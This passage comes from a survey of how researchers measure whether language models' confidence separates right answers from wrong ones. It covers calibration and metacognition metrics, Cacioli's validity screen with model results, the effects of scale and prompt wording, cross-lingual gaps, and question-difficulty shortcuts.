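Researchers in all three traditions have ways to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They started from different questions and use different terms for this quantity.

| | Calibration | Metacognition | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent discipline | Meteorology and statistics | Psychology | Risk analysis, statistics and engineering |
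| Question | Do stated probabilities match how often the model is right? | Can the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones? | How unsure is the model, and does that warn of errors? |
| Confidence is meaningful if | people can read it as a probability | it tracks correctness as well as the model's evidence allows | it reflects how widely the model's possible answers spread |
| Usual signal | Token probabilities or stated confidence | Stated confidence ratings | Spread of repeated answers |
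| Main metric | ECE | AUROC, meta-d′ and the M-ratio | AUROC and risk-coverage curves |
| Name for discrimination | Resolution or refinement | Type-2 or metacognitive sensitivity | Failure prediction or uncertainty ranking |

The names in the bottom row are not exact synonyms, and "resolution" has two meanings. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) note in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that cognitive scientists also use the word for something like discrimination, and that some consider this a better guide to metacognitive accuracy than calibration. Murphy's resolution does not depend on the order of the confidences, whereas the rank correlation that Nelson recommended turns negative when higher confidence goes with lower accuracy.

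### What the vocabulary costs

"Calibration" causes the most confusion. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, use it to mean whether confidence ranks outcomes correctly, which is discrimination. They define the term and set aside its usual sense, but someone who reads only the abstract, which says "pairwise calibration is small", could conclude that the models' percentages were wrong, when the models had only answered yes or no to whether they could solve each problem.

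Liu and colleagues list AUROC among "typical calibration measures" in their survey of metacognition. They also describe "faithful calibration", which is agreement between a model's expressed and internal uncertainty, whether or not its answers are correct. A model that expresses certainty in a wrong answer is faithful if it would give that answer every time. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes". Model A, which always gives 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense but not calibrated at all in Moran and Whiting's sense. Whether it is faithful depends on how often it would repeat each answer.

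Psychologists' terms can be just as inconsistent. Servajean and Servajean give "type 2 bias" as another name for metacognitive calibration, whereas Fleming and Lau use "bias" for a general tendency to give high or low ratings. A model that gives 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time has a high bias in Fleming and Lau's sense, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

Different names can also hide a shared method. Wang, Wu and colleagues applied a measure called DMC to multiple-choice benchmarks. Servajean and Servajean point out that DMC is closely related to meta-d′, but that its different terminology obscures the links between the fields. Psychologists have spent years documenting the M-ratio's faults, such as its slight overcorrection for task performance. A reader who does not recognise that DMC is related to the M-ratio will not know to check it for the same faults.

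Confusing sensitivity with efficiency can lead to bad advice. In selective prediction, a model with a higher d′ but a lower M-ratio can do better than a less accurate model with a higher M-ratio, although Liu and colleagues argue that it would do worse. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 has an M-ratio of 1, is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.66. An observer with a d′ of 3 that loses a third of its evidence has an M-ratio of 0.67, but it is right 93% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.80. The second observer makes fewer errors and is better at identifying them. The M-ratio is therefore more useful to someone studying a model than to someone relying on its answers.

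Even two AUROC figures may not be comparable. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) counts a refusal as an answer with zero confidence when computing AUROC, but leaves refusals out of ECE. Suppose a model answers 80 questions, gets 60 right, and gives every answer the same confidence. Its AUROC is 0.5. If it also declines 20 questions, and these count as wrong answers with zero confidence, half of all the right-wrong pairs are in the correct order and the other half are ties, so the AUROC rises to 0.75. Counting refusals this way is defensible, because declining is a real form of discrimination, but the increase doesn't show that the model's confidence in the answers it gave is any more informative.

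### Separation and borrowing

AUROC reached language model research by several routes. Servajean and Servajean credit Frank Clarke, Theodore Birdsall and Wilson Tanner, who studied how listeners detect sounds. In 1959 they distinguished two types of ROC curve, one for judgments about the world and one for judgments about whether those judgments were right. Del and colleagues credit a 1982 paper by James Hanley and Barbara McNeil, who worked on medical imaging. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* credits the idea of discriminability to Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, who tested in 2016 whether a neural network's top probability could reveal its mistakes. In each case the curve comes from signal detection theory, so the uncertainty tradition's preferred metric and the psychologists' meta-d′ have a common origin, which few papers mention.

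Liu and colleagues call work on metacognition in language models "relatively sparse and fragmented", and the fragmentation they describe is mostly within that field. Some researchers use "metacognition" for any step in which a model revises its answer, and others for a model's belief that it knows something, whether or not it is right. This disagreement doesn't show that metacognition researchers ignore the other traditions. Liu and colleagues cite Brier, Guo, Kadavath and Kuhn, and they leave calibration to existing surveys, one of which is about uncertainty estimation.

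The traditions have plenty of contact with one another. Researchers in different fields claim the same founding papers. Cacioli cites the 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues as metacognition research, Moran and Whiting cite it for calibration, and Yona and colleagues cite it as uncertainty quantification. Some people also work across the fields. The cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers co-wrote Liu and colleagues' survey, as well as *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) with the computer scientists Catarina Belem and Padhraic Smyth. The 2025 paper reports ECE as calibration and AUROC as "metacognitive discrimination", and adds an information measure like Dayan's. Nathaniel Daw, who published a theory of human confidence with Stephen Fleming in 2017, has since studied confidence in language models with Dharshan Kumaran.

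Reporting ECE and AUROC together is now common. Terranova and colleagues do so and call what AUROC measures "discriminability", while *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) uses calibration and discrimination as its two criteria. Ou and colleagues compare methods on ranking, calibration and coverage. In one set of their results, perplexity, which averages over the tokens of an answer, had a higher AUROC than the probability of the whole answer (0.710 against 0.676) but a much worse ECE (0.739 against 0.524). The choice between these two methods would therefore depend on which metric was reported.

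Del and colleagues had good reason to report only AUROC. They compared stated confidence, which is often on the wrong scale, with agreement among a few samples, and either measure can rank answers well without being a probability.

The metrics have therefore spread more widely than the reasoning behind them, including psychologists' central warning that discrimination depends on skill at the task. Servajean and Servajean say that almost all existing studies of metacognitive sensitivity in language models use measures that do not account for this skill, and they cite only a handful that use meta-d′ or something close to it.

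### Other ways to divide the field

The three-way division is open to dispute. Cacioli also counts three literatures, but the third is selective prediction. Selective prediction has its own theory and metrics, which is a reason to count it separately. But it is a use for confidence, and it can work with any signal, including a stated percentage or the spread of repeated answers. Making it the third field would also leave no obvious place for work on why a model is unsure.

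*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) separates calibration research from uncertainty research by how researchers evaluate their scores. Calibration researchers check whether scores match the probability of being right, while uncertainty researchers check whether scores help distinguish right answers from wrong ones or decide when to abstain. This distinction describes common practice well, but it would classify a psychologist who computes an AUROC from confidence ratings as an uncertainty researcher.

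Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, use a broader category, metacognition, which includes work on stated confidence and on probes as well as experiments on whether models can report their own activations. Their strict standard for introspection requires that a model's report depend on internal states that the input alone does not reveal, and that the model have a second-order representation of those states, such as "my answer was a guess". Much of what the metacognition tradition measures would not establish metacognition by this standard.

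### Is a language model literally confident?

None of these divisions settles whether a model is confident of anything. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether a statement such as "the model is 95% sure that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*" can be literally true. Philosophers call this kind of degree of belief a credence. They argue that researchers generally mean such statements literally, that the statements could be true, and that current methods may be unable to show what a model's credences are.

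Researchers who attribute confidence to language models seem to mean more than token probabilities, since they attribute confidence about films and medicine as well as about the next token. They also seem to want more than useful numbers. Kadavath and colleagues wanted honest models that accurately report their own confidence, and Stephanie Lin and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. Worrying about imitation makes sense only if there is something real to report. This reading fits those papers better than some recent ones. Cacioli, for example, does not claim that models experience doubt, and Keeling and Street allow for such exceptions.

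Keeling and Street take a credence to be a mental state that helps to cause behaviour, of the same kind that people have. Many economists use a less demanding notion, in which beliefs are whatever makes a person's choices consistent. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) describes a speaker who was using models' reported beliefs and medical decisions to infer what the models valued, and a listener who objected to the word "beliefs". The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or that they are consistent. The reply is fair, but it supports the economists' notion more than Keeling and Street's.

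Probes provide some evidence that models have credences. They can predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, so the network must contain information about truth. But a state can carry this information without being a belief. Keeling and Street point out that a probe would work just as well if the model had desires that correlated with the truth. Even a belief-like state might not be a credence, because it might not come in degrees.

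Keeling and Street then ask whether the usual signals would reveal credences if models had them. A stated percentage is one random draw from several that the model could have produced, so a single report is noisy, though repeating the question would reduce the noise. The distribution of repeated answers also depends on settings the user chooses. A low temperature makes answers more consistent, as does sampling only from the most likely tokens. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no such restriction, since this reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training. A different temperature could give better calibration, such as the 2.5 that largely corrected the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' model after RLHF. It is unclear which temperature would give the model's real credences.

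Token probabilities raise the further difficulty that they apply to words, while credences apply to claims. Suppose a model answers "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" with these probabilities:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 |
| "Absolutely" | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.20 |
| "Probably" | 0.08 |
| "Triangle" | 0.02 |

Taking the probability of "Yes" as the credence gives 0.60, but this ignores "Absolutely", which means the same thing here. Adding the two gives 0.70, but this still counts "Triangle" against the claim. Dividing by the total for "Yes", "Absolutely" and "No" gives 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78, but this leaves out "Probably", which does express an attitude to the claim. Keeling and Street see no clear way to combine an 8% chance of saying "Probably" with a 70% chance of agreeing outright. Rewording the question can also change all the numbers. Terranova and colleagues' method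 of rescaling the probabilities of option letters avoids some of these problems by restricting the possible replies. This makes the number easier to compute but doesn't show that it is a credence.

None of the three traditions' measurements would answer Keeling and Street's question, which is what a confidence number represents and does inside the model. The measurements compare the number with outcomes or with other answers. People can have credences and be badly calibrated, and a table of past rainfall can give calibrated forecasts without having credences. High discrimination doesn't establish credences either, because a separate program could rank a model's answers by how hard the questions look. Nor does high entropy, because a die roll has high entropy and a die has no credences.

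*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a proposal by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein that a belief should be accurate, coherent with other beliefs, represented uniformly across subjects, and used in producing behaviour. Calibration and discrimination are mainly evidence about accuracy. Models do poorly on coherence, since Damani and colleagues' model could give incompatible answers with confidences that added up to more than 1. The evidence that confidence is used in producing behaviour is stronger, since Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that models draw on stored information about confidence when stating a percentage. This supplies part of the link between internal state and report that Keeling and Street found missing, although a stored quantity that affects a report might still not be a credence.

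What counts as the model also matters. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, ties belief to behaviour and considers it more appropriate to attribute beliefs to a complete system, such as a chatbot, than to the bare network that predicts tokens. On that view, the temperature might be part of the system that has the beliefs rather than a distortion of them. Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine arguments that models have no mental states at all.

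### Assumptions about discrimination that need testing

People can use confidence to decide which answers to check without settling what it is, but they then rely on several assumptions:

- Confidence varies with correctness at all, and a result from one kind of question or prompt carries over to another.
- A model whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones knows something about itself, and does not merely recognise questions that are hard for every model.
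- An answer that a model gives consistently is probably correct.
- The correctness labels are accurate enough, and the errors numerous enough, for measured discrimination to be close to the real value.
- A signal that scores well on calibration or discrimination leads to better decisions.

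## Does confidence vary with correctness, and does the result carry over?

Cacioli argues that researchers in calibration, metacognition and selective prediction all assume that confidence is connected to correctness, and apply their metrics without first checking that it is.

The charge is only partly fair. Any study that reports an AUROC with a margin of error has made the check. If the whole interval lies above 0.5, right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones more often than chance would explain. Damani and colleagues found a case with no such connection, where the AUROC was 0.50. Psychologists' measures allow the same check, because a meta-d′ of zero means that confidence carries no information about correctness. The charge does apply to studies that report only ECE, on which model A scores perfectly, and to studies that give an AUROC without an interval.

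### A screen borrowed from personality tests

Personality tests such as the widely used MMPI-3 contain scales that detect people who answer "true" to everything or deny every problem. Psychologists check these scales first and do not interpret the rest of the test if they find such a pattern. Cacioli proposes a similar screen for confidence signals.

The screen uses the four-cell table of confidence against correctness. With the cut point at 0.90, model B gives high confidence to 0.25 of its wrong answers and low confidence to 0.125 of its right ones. Cacioli adds a contrast, which is the share of right answers with low confidence minus the share of wrong answers with low confidence:

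$$\frac{c}{a+c} - \frac{d}{b+d} = 0.125 - 0.75 = -0.625$$

A useful signal has a negative contrast, because low confidence should fall mostly on wrong answers. When confidence has only two levels, AUROC equals (1 − contrast)/2, which gives 0.8125 for model B, the same as before.

The screen has three main verdicts:

- A signal is invalid if at least 95% of wrong answers get high confidence, if at least half of right answers get low confidence, or if the contrast is above zero. The margin of error must also be small enough to support the finding.
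- It is indeterminate if it crosses one of these limits but the margin of error is too large, or if it crosses none but the contrast could plausibly be zero.
- It is valid only if the whole interval for the contrast lies below zero.

Model B is valid. Model A is invalid if the cut point is above 0.80, because all its right answers count as low-confidence. If the cut point is lower, all 20 of its wrong answers count as high-confidence, but 20 errors are too few to confirm the pattern, so Model A is indeterminate. Its confidence is equally uninformative either way.

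Cacioli applied the screen to 20 models from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Each model answered 452 two-choice questions testing skills such as attention, learning and social cognition, and then chose to keep or withdraw each answer. Fifteen models were valid, four were indeterminate and one was invalid. These are the five that did not pass and two that did, with AUROCs calculated from the contrasts:

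| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers kept | Right answers withdrawn | AUROC | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 0% | 95% | too few errors | Invalid |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 96% | 4% | 0.50 | Indeterminate |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 27 | 96% | 1% | 0.52 | Indeterminate |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22 | 91% | 3% | 0.53 | Indeterminate |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 87 | 52% | 38% | 0.55 | Indeterminate |
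| Gemma 3 27B | 56 | 89% | 3% | 0.54 | Valid |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 40% | 19% | 0.70 | Valid |

DeepSeek-R1 kept only 24 of its 452 answers. All 24 were right, but it withdrew 95% of its right answers, so the filter is of little use. The model may not have treated "withdraw" as an expression of doubt. Cacioli also asked the models whether they would bet on each answer being right, and R1 bet on 39% of its right answers, nearly all of which it had withdrawn. Reasoning training doesn't explain this in any simple way. DeepSeek V3.2, a related model, withdrew only 7% of its right answers, but in the Qwen pair the reasoning version kept more of its errors (96%) than the ordinary version did (73%).

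A model can count as "valid" even when its confidence is only weakly related to correctness. Gemma 3 27B passed with an AUROC of 0.54, while GPT-5.4 nano did not pass with 0.55, because its interval for the contrast just reached zero. The verdict shows whether there is evidence of any connection between confidence and correctness, but it is a poor guide to how strong that connection is.

The screen is also no better at detecting that connection than an ordinary significance test. The five models that did not pass are the same five whose decisions to keep or withdraw had no significant positive correlation with correctness. As Cacioli points out, this follows from the rule for a valid verdict. The screen's main use is to show how a signal fails. R1 withdrew nearly everything, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Thinking kept nearly everything, and the other two showed neither pattern. A different wording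 might help R1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro needs a test on which it makes more errors.

These results come from a single author, Cacioli, who revised the rules using the same data and therefore presents the verdicts as descriptions of these 20 models, not as proof that the screen works. One revision added the requirement for evidence of a connection. It reduced the pass rate of a simulated model that kept 80% of its answers at random from about 50% to between 2% and 3%. The verdicts are also unstable. When Cacioli repeated the screen on random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time. Correcting errors in grading and scoring overturned the main results of an earlier version, which the November 2026 paper replaces.

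### When nearly every answer gets 90 or more

Most users encounter confidence as a percentage rather than as a choice to keep or withdraw an answer. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) tested 33 models on up to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Each model gave a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. AUROC averaged 0.697 and ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6.

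Confidence therefore varies with correctness in most of these models, but there are exceptions. Gemma 3 1B gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of the questions, and the interval for its AUROC runs from 0.487 to 0.508, so its confidence was at best barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli found another exception in data that Daniel Yang and colleagues released in 2024, where the confidence of Qwen1.5-7B hardly varied on any of ten benchmarks and its AUROC averaged 0.501. The clearest failures are in small or older models, though Gemma 3 12B also had an AUROC of only 0.505.

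Even models whose confidence is informative use very little of the scale. The median model gave 90 or more on 91% of the MMLU questions. This ceiling effect makes the screen's verdict depend heavily on the cut point:

| Data | Cut point of 50 | Cut point of 90 or 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 33 models, up to 1,500 MMLU questions | 24 invalid | 28 or 29 valid |
| 20 models, another 500 MMLU questions | 9 invalid, 7 indeterminate | 14 or 15 valid |
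| Yang and colleagues' data, 110 pairs of model and benchmark | 94 invalid | about half valid |

With the cut point at 50, nearly all answers count as high confidence, including the wrong ones, so the models seem confident about everything. With a cut point between 90 and 95, the answers split into high and low confidence, and most models pass. At 100, most right answers fall below the cut point and the verdict returns to "invalid". The models' confidence is the same in every case, so an "invalid" verdict at 50 means that a system shouldn't use 50 as its threshold, not that the confidence is uninformative. Model B would also fail at 50, despite its AUROC of 0.8125.

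Passing at a high cut point can also be misleading. Gemma 3 12B was valid at a cut point of 95 in both MMLU samples, although its AUROC was 0.505, barely above the chance level of 0.5. A single cut point can separate right from wrong answers slightly better than chance even when the ranking as a whole does not. Trying six cut points also makes a useless signal more likely to pass at least once by chance. Cacioli therefore recommends choosing one cut point in advance and reporting the AUROC of the original percentages separately.

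Cacioli (2026) found an even more pronounced ceiling in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, after giving 524 trivia questions to seven small models. On average, the models gave 91.7% of their answers a confidence of 95 or more. Under an earlier form of the screen, with the cut point at 50, all seven models counted as invalid, but their AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. Cacioli concludes that a system can't act on a signal that is the same for 97% of its inputs. That is too strong, because the system could still send the other 3% to a human reviewer.

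However, the ceiling limits how well such a signal can separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and gives a confidence of 100 to all but eight answers. Even if all eight are wrong, its AUROC is only 0.63, because the other 22 errors have the same confidence as every right answer.

### Other questions, later versions and another way of asking

A model's overall AUROC carries over well to similar questions. Twenty of the models answered both MMLU samples, which share only 71 questions, and their AUROCs on the two samples had a correlation of 0.88.

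A model's score can still change when a test is repeated. Cacioli reran GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, three months after its first test. On 98.5% of the 598 questions common to both runs, the model was either right both times or wrong both times. Its confidence changed more, with a correlation of 0.71 between the runs, and its AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.759.

Results for separate subjects are much less dependable. Cacioli divided the MMLU questions into six groups. Across the 33 models, AUROC averaged 0.750 on applied and professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting, 0.662 on natural science and 0.655 on formal reasoning. Easier questions don't explain the difference, because accuracy was lowest on the applied subjects. But each model's strengths and weaknesses were barely consistent between one half of the questions and the other (a median correlation of about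 0.16). Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on science. Cacioli rules out sampling noise because the two intervals do not overlap, but the gap probably overstates the real difference, since it was the widest among the 33 models and came from an incomplete run. Still, a threshold that works on legal questions may work less well on scientific ones.

A new version of a model also needs its own test. AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, and from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. To find out why, Cacioli looked at the questions that each older model had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 answered 83% of these correctly, and its confidence on the rest was only 2.7 points lower, so it improved mainly by no longer making the errors. Opus 4.5 answered only 35% correctly, but its confidence on the remaining errors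 was 7.9 points lower, which Cacioli interprets as better monitoring. Part of that drop may reflect more caution on difficult questions in general, because Opus 4.5 was also less confident than Opus 4.1 on the questions it now got right.

The test with two-choice questions said almost nothing about MMLU. Across the 20 models that took both, the rank correlation between how well keep-or-withdraw decisions tracked correctness and AUROC on MMLU was −0.07. The three models that had kept or withdrawn nearly everything did well when they gave percentages:

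| Model | Keep or withdraw, two-choice questions | Percentage on MMLU, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Invalid | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Indeterminate | 0.765 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | Indeterminate | 0.745 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Valid | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Valid | 0.505 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Valid | 0.498 |

The questions and the way of asking for confidence both changed, so the comparison can't show which one matters. A correlation across 20 models is also uncertain by about 0.45 either way, so a moderate correlation might exist, but one near 0.88 is ruled out. A finding that a model "has no useful confidence" therefore applies to the questions and the way of asking that produced it.

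### Changing the rating scale

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) changed only the confidence scale between tests. They tested six main models on MMLU, school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

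They then tried shorter scales and calculated M-ratios for each. These are four of the models:

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The 0–20 scale gave the best result for every model, including a seventh added as a check. Its advantage over the 0–100 scale stayed the same for the two models retested with more randomness in token choice.

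But these M-ratios do not measure efficiency in the psychologists' sense. Two of the three question sets either have more than two possible answers or list none, and Dai and Wang define both d′ and meta-d′ by how often right and wrong answers get confidence above a threshold. A ratio of two numbers from the same table of confidence against correctness doesn't separate monitoring from skill, as the metacognition section explained.

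Some of the apparent gain may also come from where their threshold falls on each scale. With the threshold at 90% of the range, both 19 and 20 count as high on the 0–20 scale, but only 10 does on the 0–10 scale. The scale does affect the ratings themselves, because ECE, which does not use this threshold, was also lowest on the 0–20 scale for all six main models. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 0.08 to 0.05. But a lower ECE does not show that discrimination improved.

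The same caution applies to their experiment with shortened ranges. When they told the models that 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, GPT-5.2's M-ratio dropped from 0.92 to 0.69, and the other five models also did worse. The models kept giving ratings near the top instead of using the whole new range. But GPT-5.2's most common rating, 95, is above the 90% threshold on the usual scale and below it on the new one, so the threshold could account for part of the drop.

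The models' tendency to give familiar numbers is clearer when the scale has unusual endpoints. On a scale from 3 to 38, most ratings were still multiples of five, and up to 21% fell clearly outside the range. So a stated percentage depends partly on which numbers the model habitually produces.

Changing the confidence format can even disrupt a model's answers. When Cacioli replaced percentages with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the trivia questions right, down from at least 59%. This is probably because the prompt asked the models to classify "the answer above" without first asking for an answer.

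### Reading token probabilities after a different prompt

Token probabilities may seem safer, since the model does not have to choose a number. But they depend on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated this effect by keeping each question, answer, correctness label and stated confidence fixed. They then measured the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities after different prompts. They used five open models and four sets of questions, which makes 20 settings. The average AUROCs were:

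| Confidence signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probabilities after an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.721 |
| Token probabilities after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |

Token probabilities were much worse than stated confidence at separating right from wrong answers after the bare question, but better than stated confidence after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 settings, the better signal switched by more than the margin of error. AUROC, which measures this separation, depends only on how the answers are ranked, so the prompt must have changed the ranking and not just the level of the probabilities.

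Most of the improvement came with the instruction to give a short guess. This is probably because a chat model given only the question would often begin with a full sentence. The probability of a one-word answer then reflects how likely the model is to be brief as well as how likely it is to choose that answer.

Average token confidence also differed, at 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject most answers in the first case and accept most in the second. Kim and Kang found that a calibration correction fitted after one prompt doesn't carry over to the other. They recommend that a system judging its own output measure token probabilities after the prompt that produced the answer.

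This may help explain why earlier comparisons of stated confidence and token probabilities disagree, since researchers have measured token probabilities after different prompts and some do not report which prompts they used. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a related test called robustness, which measures how much the confidence changes when the wording of the prompt varies but the answer stays fixed. According to the paper, researchers had tried different prompts for stated confidence but had not systematically examined the robustness of other confidence signals.

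The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions, where the prompt already asks for a letter. AUROC changed by 0.043 on average, and which signal was better never changed. But good results on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to free text. When Terranova and colleagues removed the options from their questions and tested five mid-sized models, AUROC was only 0.554 for token probabilities and 0.564 for hedging phrases.

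Stated confidence was sensitive to how an answer was worded. Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate. On trivia questions, the usual form of a correct answer got 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form, while correct answers got only 0.056 more on average than plausible wrong ones. This is a problem for systems that ask one model to check another's answers, because phrasing can affect the rating more than correctness does.

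### From English to other languages

Terranova and colleagues compared seven widely spoken languages. Averaged over the models and confidence signals they tested, AUROC was significantly higher in English than in French, Italian, Japanese and Chinese, but not significantly higher than in German or Hindi. Across their four metrics, which include accuracy, the languages differed significantly in 46 of 84 comparisons for token probabilities but in only 10 of 84 for stated percentages, whose results varied more.

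The gap is much wider for languages with less training text. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven models on the same 500 multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. The AUROC of token probabilities was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports AUROCs of roughly 0.51 to 0.62 for four models in low-resource languages.

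Such a gap could mean that a model's confidence is a worse guide to correctness in Swahili than in English, or only that the questions are harder for it in Swahili. Grimbly tried to distinguish these explanations. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched that in the African languages, the gap almost disappeared, because confidence separated right from wrong answers poorly on those English questions too. But when Grimbly compared questions of equal difficulty, judged by how often other models got the English version wrong, most of the gap remained. Even then, the models were less accurate in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

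People who use these models are worse off whichever explanation is right. If a model gave only its most confident answers in an African language, it could answer just 7.6% of the questions while keeping its error rate no higher than in English. Recalibration that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence doesn't raise that share.

A probe may carry over better than the model's outputs do. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a probe on a model's activations while it answered questions in French, then used it in other languages without retraining. For Qwen3 8B on one set of open-ended questions, with activations taken at the end of the answer, the results were:

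| Language | AUROC of the French probe | Change from a probe trained in that language | ECE of the French probe | Change from a probe trained in that language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | – | 0.12 | – |
| Spanish | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.20 | +0.09 |
| English | 0.70 | −0.08 | 0.22 | +0.09 |
| Polish | 0.73 | −0.09 | 0.24 | +0.13 |

The French probe separated right from wrong answers in Spanish almost as well as a probe trained in Spanish, and did so well above chance in English and Polish. Its probabilities were less accurate in all three languages. Kyriakou and colleagues suggest that discrimination declines as the model represents the languages more differently, while calibration worsens mainly when the model's accuracy changes. A developer could therefore use the French probe to decide which Spanish answers to check first, but would need some labelled Spanish answers before treating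 its scores as probabilities.

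## Does a model know itself, or only which questions are hard?

Even when a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, the model may not be monitoring itself. Some questions are hard for almost every model, and a model that can identify them can give them lower confidence without any information about its own abilities.

Suppose someone who has never seen model C's answers labels 50 questions "easy" and 50 "hard", and model C then does as follows:

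| Outsider's label | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45 | 5 |
| Hard | 15 | 35 |

The 60 right and 40 wrong answers make 2,400 pairs. In 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong one to a hard question. Another 750 pairs are ties, because both questions have the same label. The AUROC of the labels is therefore

$$\frac{1{,}575 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 750}{2{,}400} = 0.8125.$$

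This equals model B's score, although the labels contain no information about model C. If model D also gets 45 easy and 15 hard questions right, the labels have the same AUROC for D, even if C and D are right on different questions.

A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. Meta-d′ doesn't solve this, because it adjusts for a model's skill at the task but not for some questions being harder for all models. To test for self-knowledge, researchers have to compare how well a model's confidence predicts whether its answers are right with how well an outsider could predict it.

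### How much the question gives away

The outside predictor can be very small. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used sBERT, a 22.7-million-parameter text encoder that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. They trained a classifier on these numbers to predict whether a much larger model, LLaMA-3-8B, would answer a question correctly. The classifier saw only the question, yet its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 on six sets of questions.

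The topic of a question alone predicts many errors, since a model may be good at science and bad at history. The format also matters, because a question with two options is easier to guess than an open one. A classifier can also learn which kinds of question have faulty answer keys. For example, if the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers count as wrong.

Seo and colleagues then trained a probe on LLaMA's own activations, recorded just before it answered. They tested both predictors on familiar subjects and on subjects that were absent from the training questions:

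| Questions | Subjects | AUROC from the question alone | AUROC from LLaMA's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts) | Familiar | 0.826 | 0.888 |
| ParaRel | New | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| Explain (long answers) | Familiar | 0.694 | 0.847 |
| Explain | New | 0.619 | 0.686 |

They treat the gap between the two columns as the model's self-awareness, which is probably too generous. LLaMA represents questions far better than sBERT, so its activations may just contain a better estimate of how hard the question is for anyone. AUROCs also aren't additive, so the gaps are rough guides. Still, the table shows that much of a probe's success can come from the question, and that this part shrinks when the subject changes.

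Token probabilities held up better on ParaRel. When Seo and colleagues told LLaMA to answer in one word, the probabilities of its most likely first tokens gave an AUROC of 0.692 on familiar subjects and 0.731 on new ones, slightly better than the probe. A single probability can hold little information about the topic, which may be why the change of subject did not lower the AUROC.

The fame of a question's subject is another clue that an outsider can see. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares models' self-rated confidence with the subject's fame and with whether the model knew the fact beforehand. The models tended to rate their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the questions with low certainty, they were slightly more confident when they knew the fact, but the correlation was only 0.134, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in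 confidence.

### Twenty models compared

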